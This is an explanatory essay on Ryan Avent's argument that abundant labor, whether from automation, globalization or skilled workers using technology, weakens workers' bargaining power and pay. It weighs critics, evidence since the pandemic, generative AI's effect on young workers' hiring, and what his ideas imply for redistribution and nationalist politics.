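# Ryan Avent on power, redistribution and politics in an age of automation

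## Who is Ryan Avent, and why does he think abundant labor weakens workers?

Ryan Avent is an economics writer best known for *The Wealth of Humans*, a 2016 book about how digital technology affects the pay and power of ordinary workers. According to a program note on Podbean, he studied economics at North Carolina State University and economic history at the London School of Economics, then worked as a consultant and as an analyst at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. He covered the global economy for The Economist from 2007 and became a senior editor and columnist there. He has since left journalism and is now director of portfolio communications at Select Equity Group, an investment firm. Early in 2026 he revived his newsletter, The Bellows, after a gap of nearly three years, as Jonathan Conway Literary Agency's *And we're back* announced. That April, Yale University Press published his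 latest book, *In Good Faith* (2026), which is about belief and trust. Avent told Lindsey (2026), in *Modern faith with Ryan Avent*, that it grew out of a chapter on company culture in *The Wealth of Humans*.

Avent's *The Wealth of Humans* (2016) joined an existing debate about technology, jobs and growth. In the early 2010s, computers were quickly getting better at driving, translating and recognizing speech, and Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee's book *Race Against the Machine* set off a wave of writing about machines taking people's jobs. Skeptics such as the economist Robert Gordon thought the great age of growth was over, and the statistics seemed to support them. Productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of work, was growing slowly, and employment kept rising. Avent accepted both the enthusiasts' view of the technology and the skeptics' reading of the statistics.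 He thought technology's effect on the supply of labor explained how both could be right.

Avent's central term is labor abundance, or a labor glut, which means that firms have far more usable labor available than they need at decent wages, whether from people, machines or foreign workers. He argues that this lowers workers' bargaining power, which is their ability to get better terms because they can refuse a deal or are hard to replace. Weaker bargaining power, he says, holds down both their pay and the labor share, the part of national income that goes to wages and benefits rather than to profits, rents and interest.

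### Where the extra labor comes from

In an essay excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, Avent attributes the glut of labor to automation, globalization and the rising productivity of a highly skilled few. Digital technology contributed to globalization by letting firms run supply chains across continents, which brought hundreds of millions of workers in China and India within reach of employers in rich countries.

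Automation makes labor more abundant. In *How Low-Paying Jobs and Weak Safety Nets Reduce Innovation and Productivity*, an article from March 2017, Avent points out that someone who loses a job to a machine still has bills to pay and looks for another job, so the economy has the person's work as well as the machine's.

The skilled few also add to the glut of labor. If one person with good software can do what ten people used to do, the other nine are available for other work. In an interview for Social Europe's *The Wealth of Humans* (2017), Avent used his own trade, journalism, as an example. He thought reporters with a rare gift for storytelling would be fine for decades, while those who wrote routine financial reports were vulnerable to both software and the next round of budget cuts. By scarce skills he means rare abilities like these, and technology raises the pay of people who have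 them while making everyone else easier to do without.

### From abundance to low pay

Avent lists what a firm can do instead of agreeing when its employees ask for a raise. It can move the work abroad, reorganize so that a few skilled people with computers do what many less skilled people did, change its contracts so that it owes its workers less, or automate. Each option makes the employer less afraid of workers refusing to work. Trade unions once countered this by withholding everyone's labor at once. *Our Workless Future*, The American Conservative's review of the book, explains that this threat loses its force when the employer can get the work done without people.

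Avent argues that a machine can weaken workers before their employer buys it. In *Ok Computer*, a later newsletter essay, he imagines that a truck able to drive any route by itself goes on sale tomorrow, with every regulatory problem already solved. Firms would not scrap their fleets, because new trucks are expensive, the old ones still run, and there are good reasons to let others find the faults first. Yet the drivers' position would worsen right away, because any demand for better pay would make the new truck look like a better purchase. Drivers with good alternatives would leave, and conditions for the rest could deteriorate for years while people still did nearly all the driving. Avent describes such technology as a reservoir of "quasi-labor" that firms can draw on when it suits them.

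This mechanism is plausible but hard to test. Counting robots would not detect it, because the damage comes before anyone installs them. For the same reason, a skeptic who finds few robots and stagnant wages can always attribute the stagnation to another cause.

Avent imagines a robot that could do the work of 30 percent of the workforce. He argues that employment wouldn't fall by 30 percent, because most of the displaced workers could not afford to stop working. They would apply for the remaining jobs, and the extra applicants would let employers offer less. Wages would fall until some people gave up on work, or until it became worthwhile to hire the rest for jobs that produce very little. His example of such a job is the fifth landscape worker on a technology magnate's household staff.

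Avent therefore forecasts badly paid work much more than mass unemployment, a point that many readers of the book missed. His forecast also depends on people accepting lower wages because the alternative is poverty, a condition that has nothing to do with technology. Automation leads to inequality where the safety net is thin. If the safety net were generous, more displaced workers could hold out for a better offer or stop working.

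Avent told Social Europe that most income growth was going to people who own companies, own land or have high skills. Company owners gain because they pay less for labor. Landowners gain from housing shortages. A truck driver who loses his job might retrain as a plumber and do well in London or Frankfurt, but those cities build too few homes for everyone who would like to do this, so people who already own property there can charge more for it. The rich also save a larger share of their income than the poor, so when more income goes to them, total spending tends to be weak, which makes jobs harder to find and further reduces workers' bargaining power.

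### The worker who makes everything

The Weekly Sift's *Social Capital and Inequality* paraphrases a thought experiment in which Avent takes this logic to its extreme. If automation went so far that the world needed only one human worker to produce everything, that worker might still work for next to nothing, even though there would be no food, clothes or electricity without someone in the job. Everyone who wanted a job would want that one, and even if it took real skill, millions of people would have the skill.

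In economists' terms, the worker's average product, total output divided by the number of workers, is the entire output of the world. The worker's marginal product, in the sense that matters for pay, is the output the world would lose if the next applicant replaced this worker, which is almost nothing. If that applicant would do the job for $10 an hour, the current worker can't insist on $11 for very long. Equitable Growth, commenting on Avent's essay, applies the same reasoning to the real economy, where most people could give their job to someone else with only a small loss of output.

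The experiment's result depends on how easily one person can replace another. If training a successor took ten years, the worker could bring the world to a halt in the meantime, and so could demand almost any wage. The applicants must also compete with each other, because if they all agreed to refuse the job below a certain wage, they would together have the power that each of them lacks alone. Finally, they have to want the money, because people with a decent income from another source would not bid the wage down to nothing.

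Real jobs fall somewhere between the extremes. A hotel cleaner in a large city is almost as easy to replace as Avent's imaginary worker, while the only electrician in a remote town is much harder to replace. Even the cleaner knows the building and the routines, so replacing her leads to mistakes and lost time. The thought experiment therefore establishes that being productive does not guarantee good pay, but it can't show how many workers are as replaceable as the one Avent imagines.

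### Why cheap labor slows the machines

Avent argues that productivity isn't soaring because labor is too cheap for firms to bother using the technology within their reach. He borrows this argument from economic history. In the eighteenth century, British workers were expensive compared with workers on the European continent, and British energy was cheap, so British firms had a reason to experiment with machines that burned fuel and saved labor. James Watt's steam engine was clever, but it first caught on only in the few places where it was profitable. Engineers there improved it, and it later paid to use it where labor was cheaper.

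Avent's modern example is the Amazon warehouse. He told Kingsley (2016), in *Too many people, not enough jobs*, that Amazon had invested in robotics, but that automating every job made no economic sense when there was a queue of people ready to work for $11 or $12 an hour.

In an invented example, a warehouse has 400 jobs that machines could do, each of 2,000 hours a year, for a total of 800,000 hours. The firm pays its workers $12 an hour, and machines would cost the equivalent of $15 an hour for the same work. That comes to $9.6 million a year for workers and $12 million for machines. Because automating would cost an extra $2.4 million a year, the firm keeps its workers, and its productivity does not rise.

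The $15 has to cover much more than the robots. Avent stresses that computing power is cheap, but working out how to reorganize a business around it is expensive. If a firm never tries, it doesn't learn how to do this, and other firms can't learn by copying it.

If the economy booms until the warehouse has to pay $16 an hour, its workers will cost $12.8 million a year, while the machines will still cost $12 million. The firm then automates and saves $800,000 a year. Output per remaining worker jumps, and 400 people start looking for jobs in nearby shops and restaurants. One warehouse would hardly move the local wage, but if many employers had to pay more than $15 at about the same time, the newly jobless might push it back down to, say, $13. At that wage, a shop that had been considering automatic tills, also at a cost of $15 an hour, would keep its cashiers. But the warehouse is unlikely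 to rehire its old staff, because it has already spent most of the money the machines cost.

In this account, the cost of the machine sets a rough ceiling on the wage. Pay can rise above it for a while, but the rise then produces a new supply of people looking for work. The ceiling also falls over time as engineers improve the machines and firms get better at using them, so cheap labor delays automation but doesn't prevent it. Avent's interviewer at Social Europe suggested as much, recalling that the manufacturer Foxconn had replaced about 20,000 low-paid workers in China with robots that paid for themselves within a year. Avent agreed that this was a race to the bottom that people were bound to lose.

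### The labor trilemma

The same reasoning underlies what Avent calls a trilemma. In *Revenge of the robots*, he says labor markets are unlikely ever again to generate work that employs masses of people, pays well and resists automation. New work can have at most two of these properties.

Warehouse work at $16 an hour employs many people at a decent wage, which gives employers a reason to automate it. In *The Wealth of Humans*, a summary of the book, Fox (2017) gives examples of other combinations of pay, number of jobs and resistance to automation. Cheap solar panels created plenty of work for installers, and a robot can't easily climb around on an unfamiliar roof. But once the panels are cheap, labor makes up most of the customer's bill, so a large raise for installers would increase the price and drive customers away. Care work is similar, as machines take over the more technical tasks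 and leave people with the bedside manner and the unpleasant chores, which a great many people are qualified to do. Artisanal goods such as hand-made cheese can support a good income, and buyers like them partly because no machine made them, but only a limited number of people can afford them.

This is a persuasive description of these jobs, but it's weaker as a general law because it claims that mass work which resists automation must pay badly. For much of the last century, pay for such work kept rising. The economist William Baumol explained that when factories become more productive and raise wages, schools and hospitals have to raise theirs too or lose their staff, even though a teacher teaches no more pupils than before. Fox's summary describes this effect in connection with Henry Ford's car plants. But the effect lasts only as long as the productive firms are hiring. If they can grow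 with hardly any new workers, a care home has no rival employer to match. So the trilemma isn't independent evidence that labor is abundant. It holds if there is already a glut of workers, but if labor became scarce again, care workers could get raises much as teachers once did.

### Do labor markets clear?

Many economists think this account is mistaken. They say a surplus doesn't last in a functioning market, because the price falls until buyers take everything on offer. New technology also makes goods cheaper, which leaves people with money to spend on other things that somebody has to produce, and human wants have no obvious limit. The Adam Smith Institute's *We've got to get this right about the robots* goes further, arguing that automation raises the rewards to labor.

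Avent accepts that the labor market clears. He told Kingsley that wages adjust, and that the market absorbs the extra workers by getting them to accept low pay. High employment is therefore not evidence against his view. Climateer Investing's *A 'crisis of abundance' initially seems like a paradox* (2016) reproduces part of an interview in which Derek Thompson of The Atlantic pressed him on this point, noting that American unemployment had been at or below 5 percent all year and that private employers had added jobs for 77 months in a row. Avent replied that wages were still growing more slowly than one would expect seven years into a recovery, and that Britain had record employment but worse wage growth than America and most of Europe.

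That reply deals with the prediction of mass unemployment, which Avent never made. It is a weaker answer to the argument about new spending. If people spend the money automation saves them on things that take a lot of labor to provide, employers will compete for workers and wages will rise, even with a glut of labor. For pay to fall or stagnate, much of the gain must go to people who save it, or the new spending must go to products that need few workers. Avent thinks both are happening. His argument also requires that cheaper goods not make up for low wages. He can point out that phones and cars have become cheaper while housing, education and health care, which take up much of a modest income, have not.

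Both sides can cite history. New industries did eventually employ the people whom machines displaced, at much higher wages than their grandparents had earned. But Avent notes that living standards grew slowly and intermittently, if at all, for the first century of the Industrial Revolution, and that broad prosperity came only after workers had won the right to organize and governments had built schools and safety nets. Schooling in particular kept people useful to employers as machines improved. He doubts that education can do this again on the same scale, because high school completion in rich countries has stalled at around 90 percent and college completion at below half.

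Weak spending after the financial crisis could also explain everything Avent observed in 2016. It would produce slow wage growth, little investment in machines and poor productivity even if technology had not created a glut of labor. If weak demand was the whole problem, pay at the bottom should rise and keep rising once spending recovers. If Avent is right, higher pay should set off a wave of automation within a few years and bring the glut back. He accepted this test in 2021, writing that he would have "egg on my face" if warehouse hiring and warehouse wages both kept climbing for years.

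## Has the labor market behaved as Avent expected?

Brad DeLong, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, thought weak spending explained most of what troubled workers in the 2010s. In Equitable Growth's *Fifteen Theses on “The Wealth of Humans” and “After Piketty”* (2017), his notes for a discussion of Avent's book, he called slack demand the principal problem of the previous ten years and expected it to last at least ten more. He wrote that in a "high-pressure" economy, like those of the 1960s and the late 1990s, most of the economic problems of 2017 would be much smaller, though they would not vanish. He added that in the late 1990s people overwhelmingly saw robots and artificial intelligence as opportunities.

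DeLong disagreed with Avent more about timing than direction. He thought machines would eventually take over mental work, as they had already taken over much physical work. He also expected markets to fund the wrong kind of AI, because a large manufacturer that pays for research into replacing its workers keeps much of the saving, while someone who invents a tool that helps workers in thousands of small businesses captures very little of the benefit. On this view, stronger demand could fix the labor market problems of the 2010s, but the problem Avent described could still arise in a later decade.

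Other critics think Avent blames technology too much and politics too little. Fox says this was the main objection among readers who reviewed the book on Amazon, some of them very well informed. They argue that governments can raise the demand for labor, for instance with building programs, and that social conventions can push up wages. According to Fox, Avent grants that policy everywhere has tilted toward the wealthy but holds that the essential problem is structural. That view is hard to reconcile with his own history of industrialization, in which unions, schools and safety nets did much to spread prosperity.

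Avent later moved toward these critics. In *Ok Computer*, from late 2019, he regretted having turned so reluctantly to organized labor as a remedy in the book. He also conceded that firms might neglect automation because they had so much power over pay and so little competition for customers. If so, low wages and poor productivity could occur together without a glut of labor, though he thought technology might have contributed to that market power too.

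International comparisons also suggest that automation alone doesn't determine how workers fare. In Noahpinion's *American workers need lots and lots of robots*, Noah Smith pointed out that South Korea, Japan, Germany and Sweden use far more industrial robots than the United States. None of them has a serious unemployment problem, and all employ a larger share of their workers in manufacturing. This is only weak evidence against Avent, because he forecast bad pay rather than unemployment and because countries with large car industries buy more robots anyway.

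### The pandemic boom

The pandemic brought something close to the high-pressure economy DeLong had wanted. In *Revenge of the robots*, written in the autumn of 2021, Avent described how relief payments had given people who were not rich a vast amount of money to spend. Spending surged, and the economy recovered much faster than it had in the 2010s. The payments also gave households savings, so workers could take their time choosing a job.

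By then Amazon employed about a million people and paid starting wages of around $18 an hour in its logistics jobs. Avent thought this set a rough wage floor wherever the company was hiring. A nearby employer could match Amazon, pay slightly less for pleasanter work, or go without staff. Amazon's logistics jobs employed large numbers of people at decent pay, which Avent's trilemma allows only if machines can do the work.

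Avent conceded that weak demand had been the biggest problem for workers in the 2010s "to an overwhelming degree," as the demand camp had argued, and that the pandemic experiment had settled the question. This was a large concession because his book had treated technology as the main cause, although it had also described weak demand as one result of abundant labor.

He may have conceded too much. The relief payments raised spending, but they also gave people an income that didn't depend on their employer, which strengthens workers' bargaining power even when labor is abundant. Under both theories, pay at the bottom should rise. Telling them apart requires looking at what happened after the savings ran out.

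Avent still expected expensive labor to push firms to automate, which would bring back the glut of workers. He thought warehouse jobs were especially vulnerable and that truck driving would take longer to automate. He compared automation's untapped potential to that of remote work, which had been technically possible for years before the pandemic made firms try it.

Some of this could happen without robots. His example is a supermarket that can't find cashiers at the wage it can afford. The lines get longer, and some customers start ordering groceries online, from large warehouses that need fewer hours of labor for each sale. Productivity in the grocery trade rises, and unless people buy far more food, the trade needs fewer workers. Cheap restaurants might lose customers to delivery in a similar way. For a while, reorganizing these businesses would keep people employed.

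Avent thought the boom might end in two ways. New methods might improve with use and spread into more industries, which would finally justify the alarm about automation. Or a few industries might reorganize, wage growth might slow, and the economy might slip back into weak demand after a one-time rise in productivity. He admitted that the boom might end in neither way. Because he allowed for so many outcomes, his prediction is difficult to refute except by the test he named himself, which is years of rising employment and pay for logistics workers without degrees.

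### Wages, productivity and the labor share since then

By that test, Avent has not been proved wrong. Amazon had about 1.6 million employees worldwide at the end of 2021 and slightly fewer at the end of 2024, according to its annual reports. In 2025 it announced that it had deployed its millionth robot. But Amazon had also built more warehouses than it needed during the pandemic, when people were shopping from home, so its hiring would probably have stalled even without better machines.

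Pay at the bottom followed a similar course. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Wage Growth Tracker compares the same people's pay a year apart. By this measure, pay grew fastest for the lowest-paid quarter of American workers in the years after the pandemic, but by 2025 it was growing more slowly for them than for the highest-paid quarter. This is roughly what Avent expected, but higher interest rates are a simpler explanation. His forecast was conditional on the Federal Reserve not overreacting to inflation, and the Fed then raised its main rate from near zero to above 5 percent in less than a year and a half. Whether or not that was an overreaction, higher rates reduce spending and hiring, so they would have slowed wage growth even without automation.

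Productivity growth has picked up since 2016, when the figures puzzled Avent, but it is not unusually fast. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour grew by more than 2 percent in 2024, compared with little more than 1 percent a year for most of the 2010s. Over a decade, growth of 2.1 percent a year would raise output per hour by about 23 percent, while growth of 1.1 percent would raise it by about 12 percent. But the American average since the Second World War is also slightly above 2 percent, and automation on a scale that created a glut of workers should produce faster growth than that.

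The fall in the labor share fits Avent's account better. The US share has dropped since about 2000, and much of the drop came in roughly the first decade, when imports from China were growing quickly. This timing fits his theory that foreign workers add to the glut of labor, but it also means that recent advances in AI can explain only part of the fall.

The labor share is hourly pay divided by output per hour, with both measured in the same prices. It falls whenever output per hour grows faster than pay, whatever the reason. Suppose the share starts at 60 percent, output per hour grows by 2 percent and pay grows by 1 percent. After a year the share is 60 × 1.01 ÷ 1.02, or about 59.4 percent. Workers are better off, but their pay has grown only half as fast as output per hour.

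If technology weakens workers' bargaining power, pay should lag behind output in this way. But pay also lags when unions decline, when a few firms dominate their industries and can charge more, or when income shifts toward businesses that employ few people. Part of the fall in the labor share may not be a gain for owners. Many measures count the money firms set aside to replace worn-out equipment as part of total income. Computer chips wear out or become obsolete much faster than buildings, so a shift toward computers can lower the measured labor share without making owners richer. The labor share can therefore be evidence against a theory that predicts workers will take a growing part of income, but it can't distinguish Avent's explanation from the others.

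### Young workers and generative AI

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used data from ADP, which handles payrolls for American employers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. They matched each job title to an occupation and sorted the occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. For each age band, they compared employment in these groups with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

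They found no general loss of jobs. Employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

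Firms employed fewer young people mostly because they hired fewer, not because they dismissed more. The declines were in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mainly use it to help with their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, especially around the start of the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires, and it is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. The sample leans toward large firms and highly exposed occupations.

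Interest rates are again a rival explanation. According to a Brookings research review, Iscenko and Millet found that job advertisements in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared and at about the time rates went up. The review also covers Eckhardt and Goldschlag, who used a national household survey and found that unemployment had risen less among exposed workers than among others. But that survey is too small to show much about 22-year-olds in particular occupations. The main evidence against the interest-rate explanation is that the gap in the ADP data kept widening until mid-2026, long after rates had peaked.

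Canadian research gives less support to the AI explanation. Statistics Canada found little sign that AI caused a fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. An earlier study for the agency, Mehdi and Frenette's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, compared occupations by their exposure to AI and by how well AI complements the people in them. Employment generally grew in all of them between November 2022 and December 2025. As Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce* notes, growth was weaker for people under 30, but also for people without a bachelor's degree, who are less likely to do the office work that language models are good at.

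Even so, the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people have had more trouble getting work in highly exposed occupations since 2019, while people have continued to lose or leave those jobs at about the same rate as in other occupations. France has a similar pattern. In *Generative AI*, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Contract terminations fell too, and firms that use AI intensively employ about as many people overall as one would expect from other firms' records.

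These hiring figures matter for bargaining power because a worker's threat to leave depends on other jobs being available. When few people are being hired, employees can lose bargaining power even if few are losing their jobs. Avent's truck drivers are in a similar situation, since their position worsens while they are still driving.

One finding fits his account less well. He expected displaced workers to crowd into other jobs and push down pay, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms had adjusted the number of young workers, not their base pay. Their method can't rule out the effect he described, because it compares occupations exposed to AI with unexposed ones. If young people who can't become programmers apply to be sales assistants or electricians instead, pay may fall in the unexposed jobs too, and the comparison would miss any loss the two groups share. Testing for that effect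 would require comparing what young people earn across the whole market with what they would have earned without AI, which nobody can observe directly.

### What if skills stop being scarce?

The timing has surprised Avent more than the direction. In 2017 he told Social Europe that gifted storytellers would outlast writers of routine reports, and he gave the storytellers at least "the next 30, 40 years." He was right about the order. AI has advanced most easily in routine work that follows known rules, and experienced workers have so far held their ground. But his estimate of how long the storytellers had now looks too long.

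*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) describes an OpenAI test in which AI models and professionals completed the same work assignments from 44 occupations. The assignments took people seven hours on average, and people with long experience in the field judged the results. By March 2026, the judges rated the best model's work at least as good as the professional's in 83 percent of cases. On a different test, which used freelance projects that take people several days, the best system that month met the human standard only about 4 percent of the time. AI companies have released much stronger models since then.

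Avent's prediction about what would set off automation has also held up poorly. In 2021 he expected high wages to push firms toward machines, starting in warehouses. Instead, the clearest signs of displacement are among young office workers, and those signs grew while the labor market was cooling. Firms turned to AI because it became good and cheap enough to compete with junior staff, not because those staff had suddenly become expensive. Avent's model allows for falling machine prices as well as rising wages, but in 2021 he focused on wages.

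The book counted people with scarce skills among the winners. Its argument can be extended to a case Avent did not forecast in 2016, in which AI makes those skills abundant too. Clients have a much stronger reason to replace a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour with a machine than employers have to replace a warehouse worker who earns $16. Tawil describes an experiment at Procter & Gamble in which individual employees with AI matched teams without it on product development problems. If that became normal, many professionals would have to look for other work, and their competition for lower-paid jobs would hold down wages there. Pay differences among workers might then shrink even as labor's share of income fell, and the largest gap would be between people who live from work and people who live from property.

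Two things could soften or delay this. Cheap expertise benefits everyone who buys it, and it might raise nurses' pay by letting them take on tasks that now require a doctor. Experience may also become scarcer before it becomes abundant. If firms stop hiring beginners, fewer people will acquire the practical knowledge that employers still value in older staff, and those who already have it could charge more for a while.

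### Could automation raise workers' incomes?

The economist Benjamin Jones thinks workers could benefit from AI even if it takes most of their present jobs, provided it does those jobs extremely well. He argues in AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) that automation makes whatever it produces cheap, so people shift their spending to the things machines still can't do. Farming once employed 80 to 90 percent of American workers and now employs less than 2 percent, yet real income per worker is about 25 times its late eighteenth-century level. A pound of corn costs about 10 cents at the farm, while a one-pound bag of corn chips costs about $4. Most of the difference pays for transport, processing and shop work, much of which still needs people.

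An invented example shows why the quality of the machine matters so much. Suppose a product takes two steps, each requiring an hour of work at $10. A machine then takes over the first step, and the people who did it find work on the second step at the same wage.

| Who does the first step | Price of the product | How much of it an hour's pay buys | Labor's share of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker, for $10 | $20.00 | 0.50 | 100 percent |
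| A machine, for $9 | $19.00 | 0.53 | 53 percent |
| A machine, for 10 cents | $10.10 | 0.99 | 99 percent |

Workers gain almost nothing from the $9 machine, and its owner receives nearly half of the price. With the 10-cent machine, an hour's pay buys almost twice as much as before, and labor still receives nearly all the income.

Avent would object to the assumption that displaced workers find other jobs at the same wage. If they crowd into the second step, its pay falls. With the $9 machine, a fall from $10 to $9 an hour eliminates the gain. With the 10-cent machine, pay would have to fall below 10 cents before an hour's work bought less of the product than it used to. Jones's argument can therefore hold even if crowding lowers pay a great deal, as long as the machine is cheap enough and workers buy the things it makes cheaper. A worker who spends half her pay on rent gains much less.

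Avent's reasoning suggests why the bad case may be common. Firms adopt a machine once it is slightly cheaper than a worker, rather than waiting until it is a hundred times cheaper, so a new technology may pass through the range in which Jones thinks workers do worst. How long it stays there depends on how quickly its cost falls. Jones is optimistic about this because computers are fast and electricity is cheap compared with wages. So far, though, the labor share has been falling, while his favorable case implies it should rise.

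Jones also accepts that a transition that happens too fast can fail. In the Captain Swing riots of 1830, English farm laborers destroyed the threshing machines that had taken their winter work. There were few or no riots in areas with plenty of other jobs. The laborers could not vote, and landowners had already enclosed much of the common land that might have supported them.

His argument depends on there still being some work that people do better or more cheaply than machines. He doubts that AI will take over every task anytime soon, but he agrees that if it did, nearly all income would go to whoever owned the machines, and what everyone else received would depend on political decisions.

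## Who should share in social wealth, and why does he expect a nationalist backlash?

If wages stop spreading wealth widely, societies have to decide who else is entitled to a share of it. Avent first asks where wealth comes from. He thinks the most valuable asset in a modern economy is social capital, meaning shared knowledge and norms that are valuable only within a group that holds them.

A welder's skill is human capital, because the welder can take it to another employer. Knowing how things get done at one firm is social capital. That knowledge is useless elsewhere, and it isn't worth much even at that firm unless enough colleagues have it too. A country's rule of law works the same way. In a passage The Weekly Sift quotes, Avent notes that an appreciation for property rights has no value unless a whole community shares it. An engineer can earn more in Germany than in Yemen partly because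 German courts enforce contracts and strangers mostly keep their word.

The Weekly Sift uses Google to show how social capital differs from other kinds of capital. If Google broke up, its shareholders could sell the buildings and patents, and its engineers would take their training to other jobs, but the company's way of working would vanish. Yet the shareholders receive most of what that way of working earns. In a review for the Catholic magazine America, Malesic (2017) quotes Avent as saying that social capital "lives in the heads of the people who make the economy go," while its benefits go disproportionately to the owners of financial capital.

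In *You Might Have Earned It*, an excerpt from the 2016 book, Avent uses his own job as an example. Many people could have written for The Economist if given the chance to learn its culture. He worked long hours mainly to keep one of a few positions that came with a share of what the whole group produced. His extra effort raised the firm's profits a little and barely raised his own pay through its profit-sharing program, but it helped make him look indispensable.

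### From "made by many" to "owed to all"

Avent makes the same argument about Bill Gates, whose fortune was then about $70 billion. He grants that it would not exist without Gates's ingenuity and effort, but finds it much easier to imagine someone else making that fortune in modern America than Gates making it in eighteenth-century France or today's Central African Republic. At some point, he adds, Microsoft as an organization mattered more to Gates's wealth than Gates did. He concludes that people don't really create their own fortunes, but inherit them, occupy a niche that the state protects, or start a group that becomes productive and keep a large part of what it earns.

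The comparison weakens the claim that Gates deserves everything he owns, but it doesn't show how much he does deserve. Suppose a software company is worth $100 billion. Without its founder, somebody else would have built a similar company worth $90 billion. There would be no company without the country's laws, engineers and customers. Measured by what would be lost without them, the founder contributed $10 billion and society contributed $100 billion. Those contributions add up to more than the company is worth, so we can't use them to divide its value.

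The argument would also count against people Avent wants to help. If Gates deserves less because someone else could have taken his place, a hotel cleaner deserves even less, and Avent's imaginary worker who produces everything deserves almost nothing. Avent uses replaceability to explain that worker's low pay, not to justify it, and he can't consistently use it to judge what people deserve only when they are rich.

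Defenders of large fortunes reject his starting point. An essay at Cafe Hayek (2019), a free-market economics blog, argues that people like Gates created their wealth by pleasing unusually many customers, and that discouraging such fortunes discourages great service to others. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept only about 2 percent of the value their innovations created, with most of the rest going to consumers. This is a good reason to be careful about how heavily to tax founders, but it concerns incentives. A society could pay founders enough to keep them inventing without believing they deserve every dollar.

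Even if a group largely created a fortune, that doesn't mean everyone in the world is owed a share. Microsoft's engineers helped create the company's wealth, as did the taxpayers who funded American universities, but a child in Bangladesh did not. On a strict reading of "those who made it should own it," Avent's argument would move wealth from shareholders to employees and fellow citizens, but not to people in other countries.

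To get further, Avent needs a different premise, that people are heirs. Nobody alive invented contract law or the scientific method, so no living person can claim them as their own work. The Weekly Sift compares this with Thomas Paine's argument in *Agrarian Justice* (1797). Paine thought farmers deserved to own their improvements to land but not the land itself, which had belonged to everyone, and he wanted landowners to pay for the land. The analogy works well for knowledge, which one person can use without leaving less for others, but less well for institutions. Land existed before anyone farmed it, whereas courts and honest government last only as long as people maintain them, and those people have a claim that outsiders lack. Avent accepts that members can credibly argue that their contribution earns them a share, but he denies that it gives them an exclusive right to be members.

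### Why sharing makes people want to exclude

Sharing wealth within a group gives its members a reason to keep the group small. Suppose a firm divides a $12 million bonus equally among 1,000 engineers and 200 cleaners and canteen staff, so each person gets $10,000. If the firm instead hires a contractor to do the cleaning and cooking at the same cost, each engineer gets $12,000.

The Weekly Sift observes that the janitors at Henry Ford's plants worked for Ford, while a modern technology company is likely to contract out such work. This lets the company be generous to its own workers while tightly controlling who gets to be one. The economists Deborah Goldschmidt and Johannes Schmieder found that when German firms contracted out cleaning, catering, security and logistics, pay in those jobs fell by roughly 10 to 15 percent compared with similar jobs that stayed in-house.

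Countries have a similar motive to restrict immigration or deny benefits to immigrants. Avent says openness brings broad benefits but localized costs, which gives the people who bear them a selfish reason to oppose it. He compares this attitude to mercantilism, the eighteenth-century belief that one country could get richer only at the expense of another. Adam Smith showed that trade could benefit both sides, but Avent thinks Smith's account is incomplete because self-interest also affects whom people will accept as members of their society.

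Avent's interviewer at Social Europe suggested that the public might own some of the robots. Avent liked the idea and compared new technology to an oil discovery, whose revenue a country might put into a fund that supports everyone. But he didn't know who should count as an owner. If only citizens count, immigrant workers become second-class. If everyone who arrives gets a share, citizens will probably press the government to shut immigrants out, which leaves people in poorer countries worse off.

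If a fund earns $100 billion a year and divides it equally among 50 million citizens, each receives $2,000. If five million immigrants then arrive and receive equal shares, and the fund earns no more than before, each payment falls to about $1,818. To keep payments from falling, the immigrants' work would have to add an average of at least $2,000 each to the fund's annual income. Many immigrants might add that much through the profits of the companies they work for, but voters would notice the smaller payment more easily than the larger profits.

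Excluding the immigrants protects the $2,000 but may hurt citizens who depend mostly on their wages. Immigrants with no payment to fall back on would add to the competition for badly paid jobs.

A waiting period would make the choice less stark. Alaska pays a yearly dividend from its oil fund to residents, including many noncitizens, once they have lived there for a full calendar year. But Alaska can't close its border to other Americans, so its experience is weak evidence of what a country would do. A ten-year wait would protect the fund better than a one-year wait, but it would keep newcomers in second-class status for longer.

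### Brexit, Trump and the closed city

Avent expected abundant labor to intensify this conflict. As Malesic explains, falling pay for less skilled work gives more people a reason to move to the places richest in social capital, while residents have a reason to keep them out. Avent says no anti-poverty program in the world is as successful as access to American society, which is why so many people want it.

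In September 2016, three months after Britain voted to leave the European Union, Kingsley suggested to Avent that Brexit and the campaigns of Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders came from people left behind by globalization and technology. Avent was troubled that the new politics had turned so quickly to "who we can exclude and how excluding others will make life better." He added that this often happens.

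He blamed residents of thriving cities too, not only the people who voted for Brexit or Trump. In 2011 he had argued in *The Gated City*, a short book, that America's most productive places should build more housing. He told Social Europe that residents of thriving cities built too few homes for displaced workers and didn't necessarily want foreigners working nearby. He called this the subtext of the Brexit debate. London voted heavily to remain in the European Union, yet its housing shortage keeps out British workers as well as foreign ones. In San Francisco, as Malesic recounts from the book, the biggest winners from the technology boom were the owners of real estate, who in effect decide who can live there.

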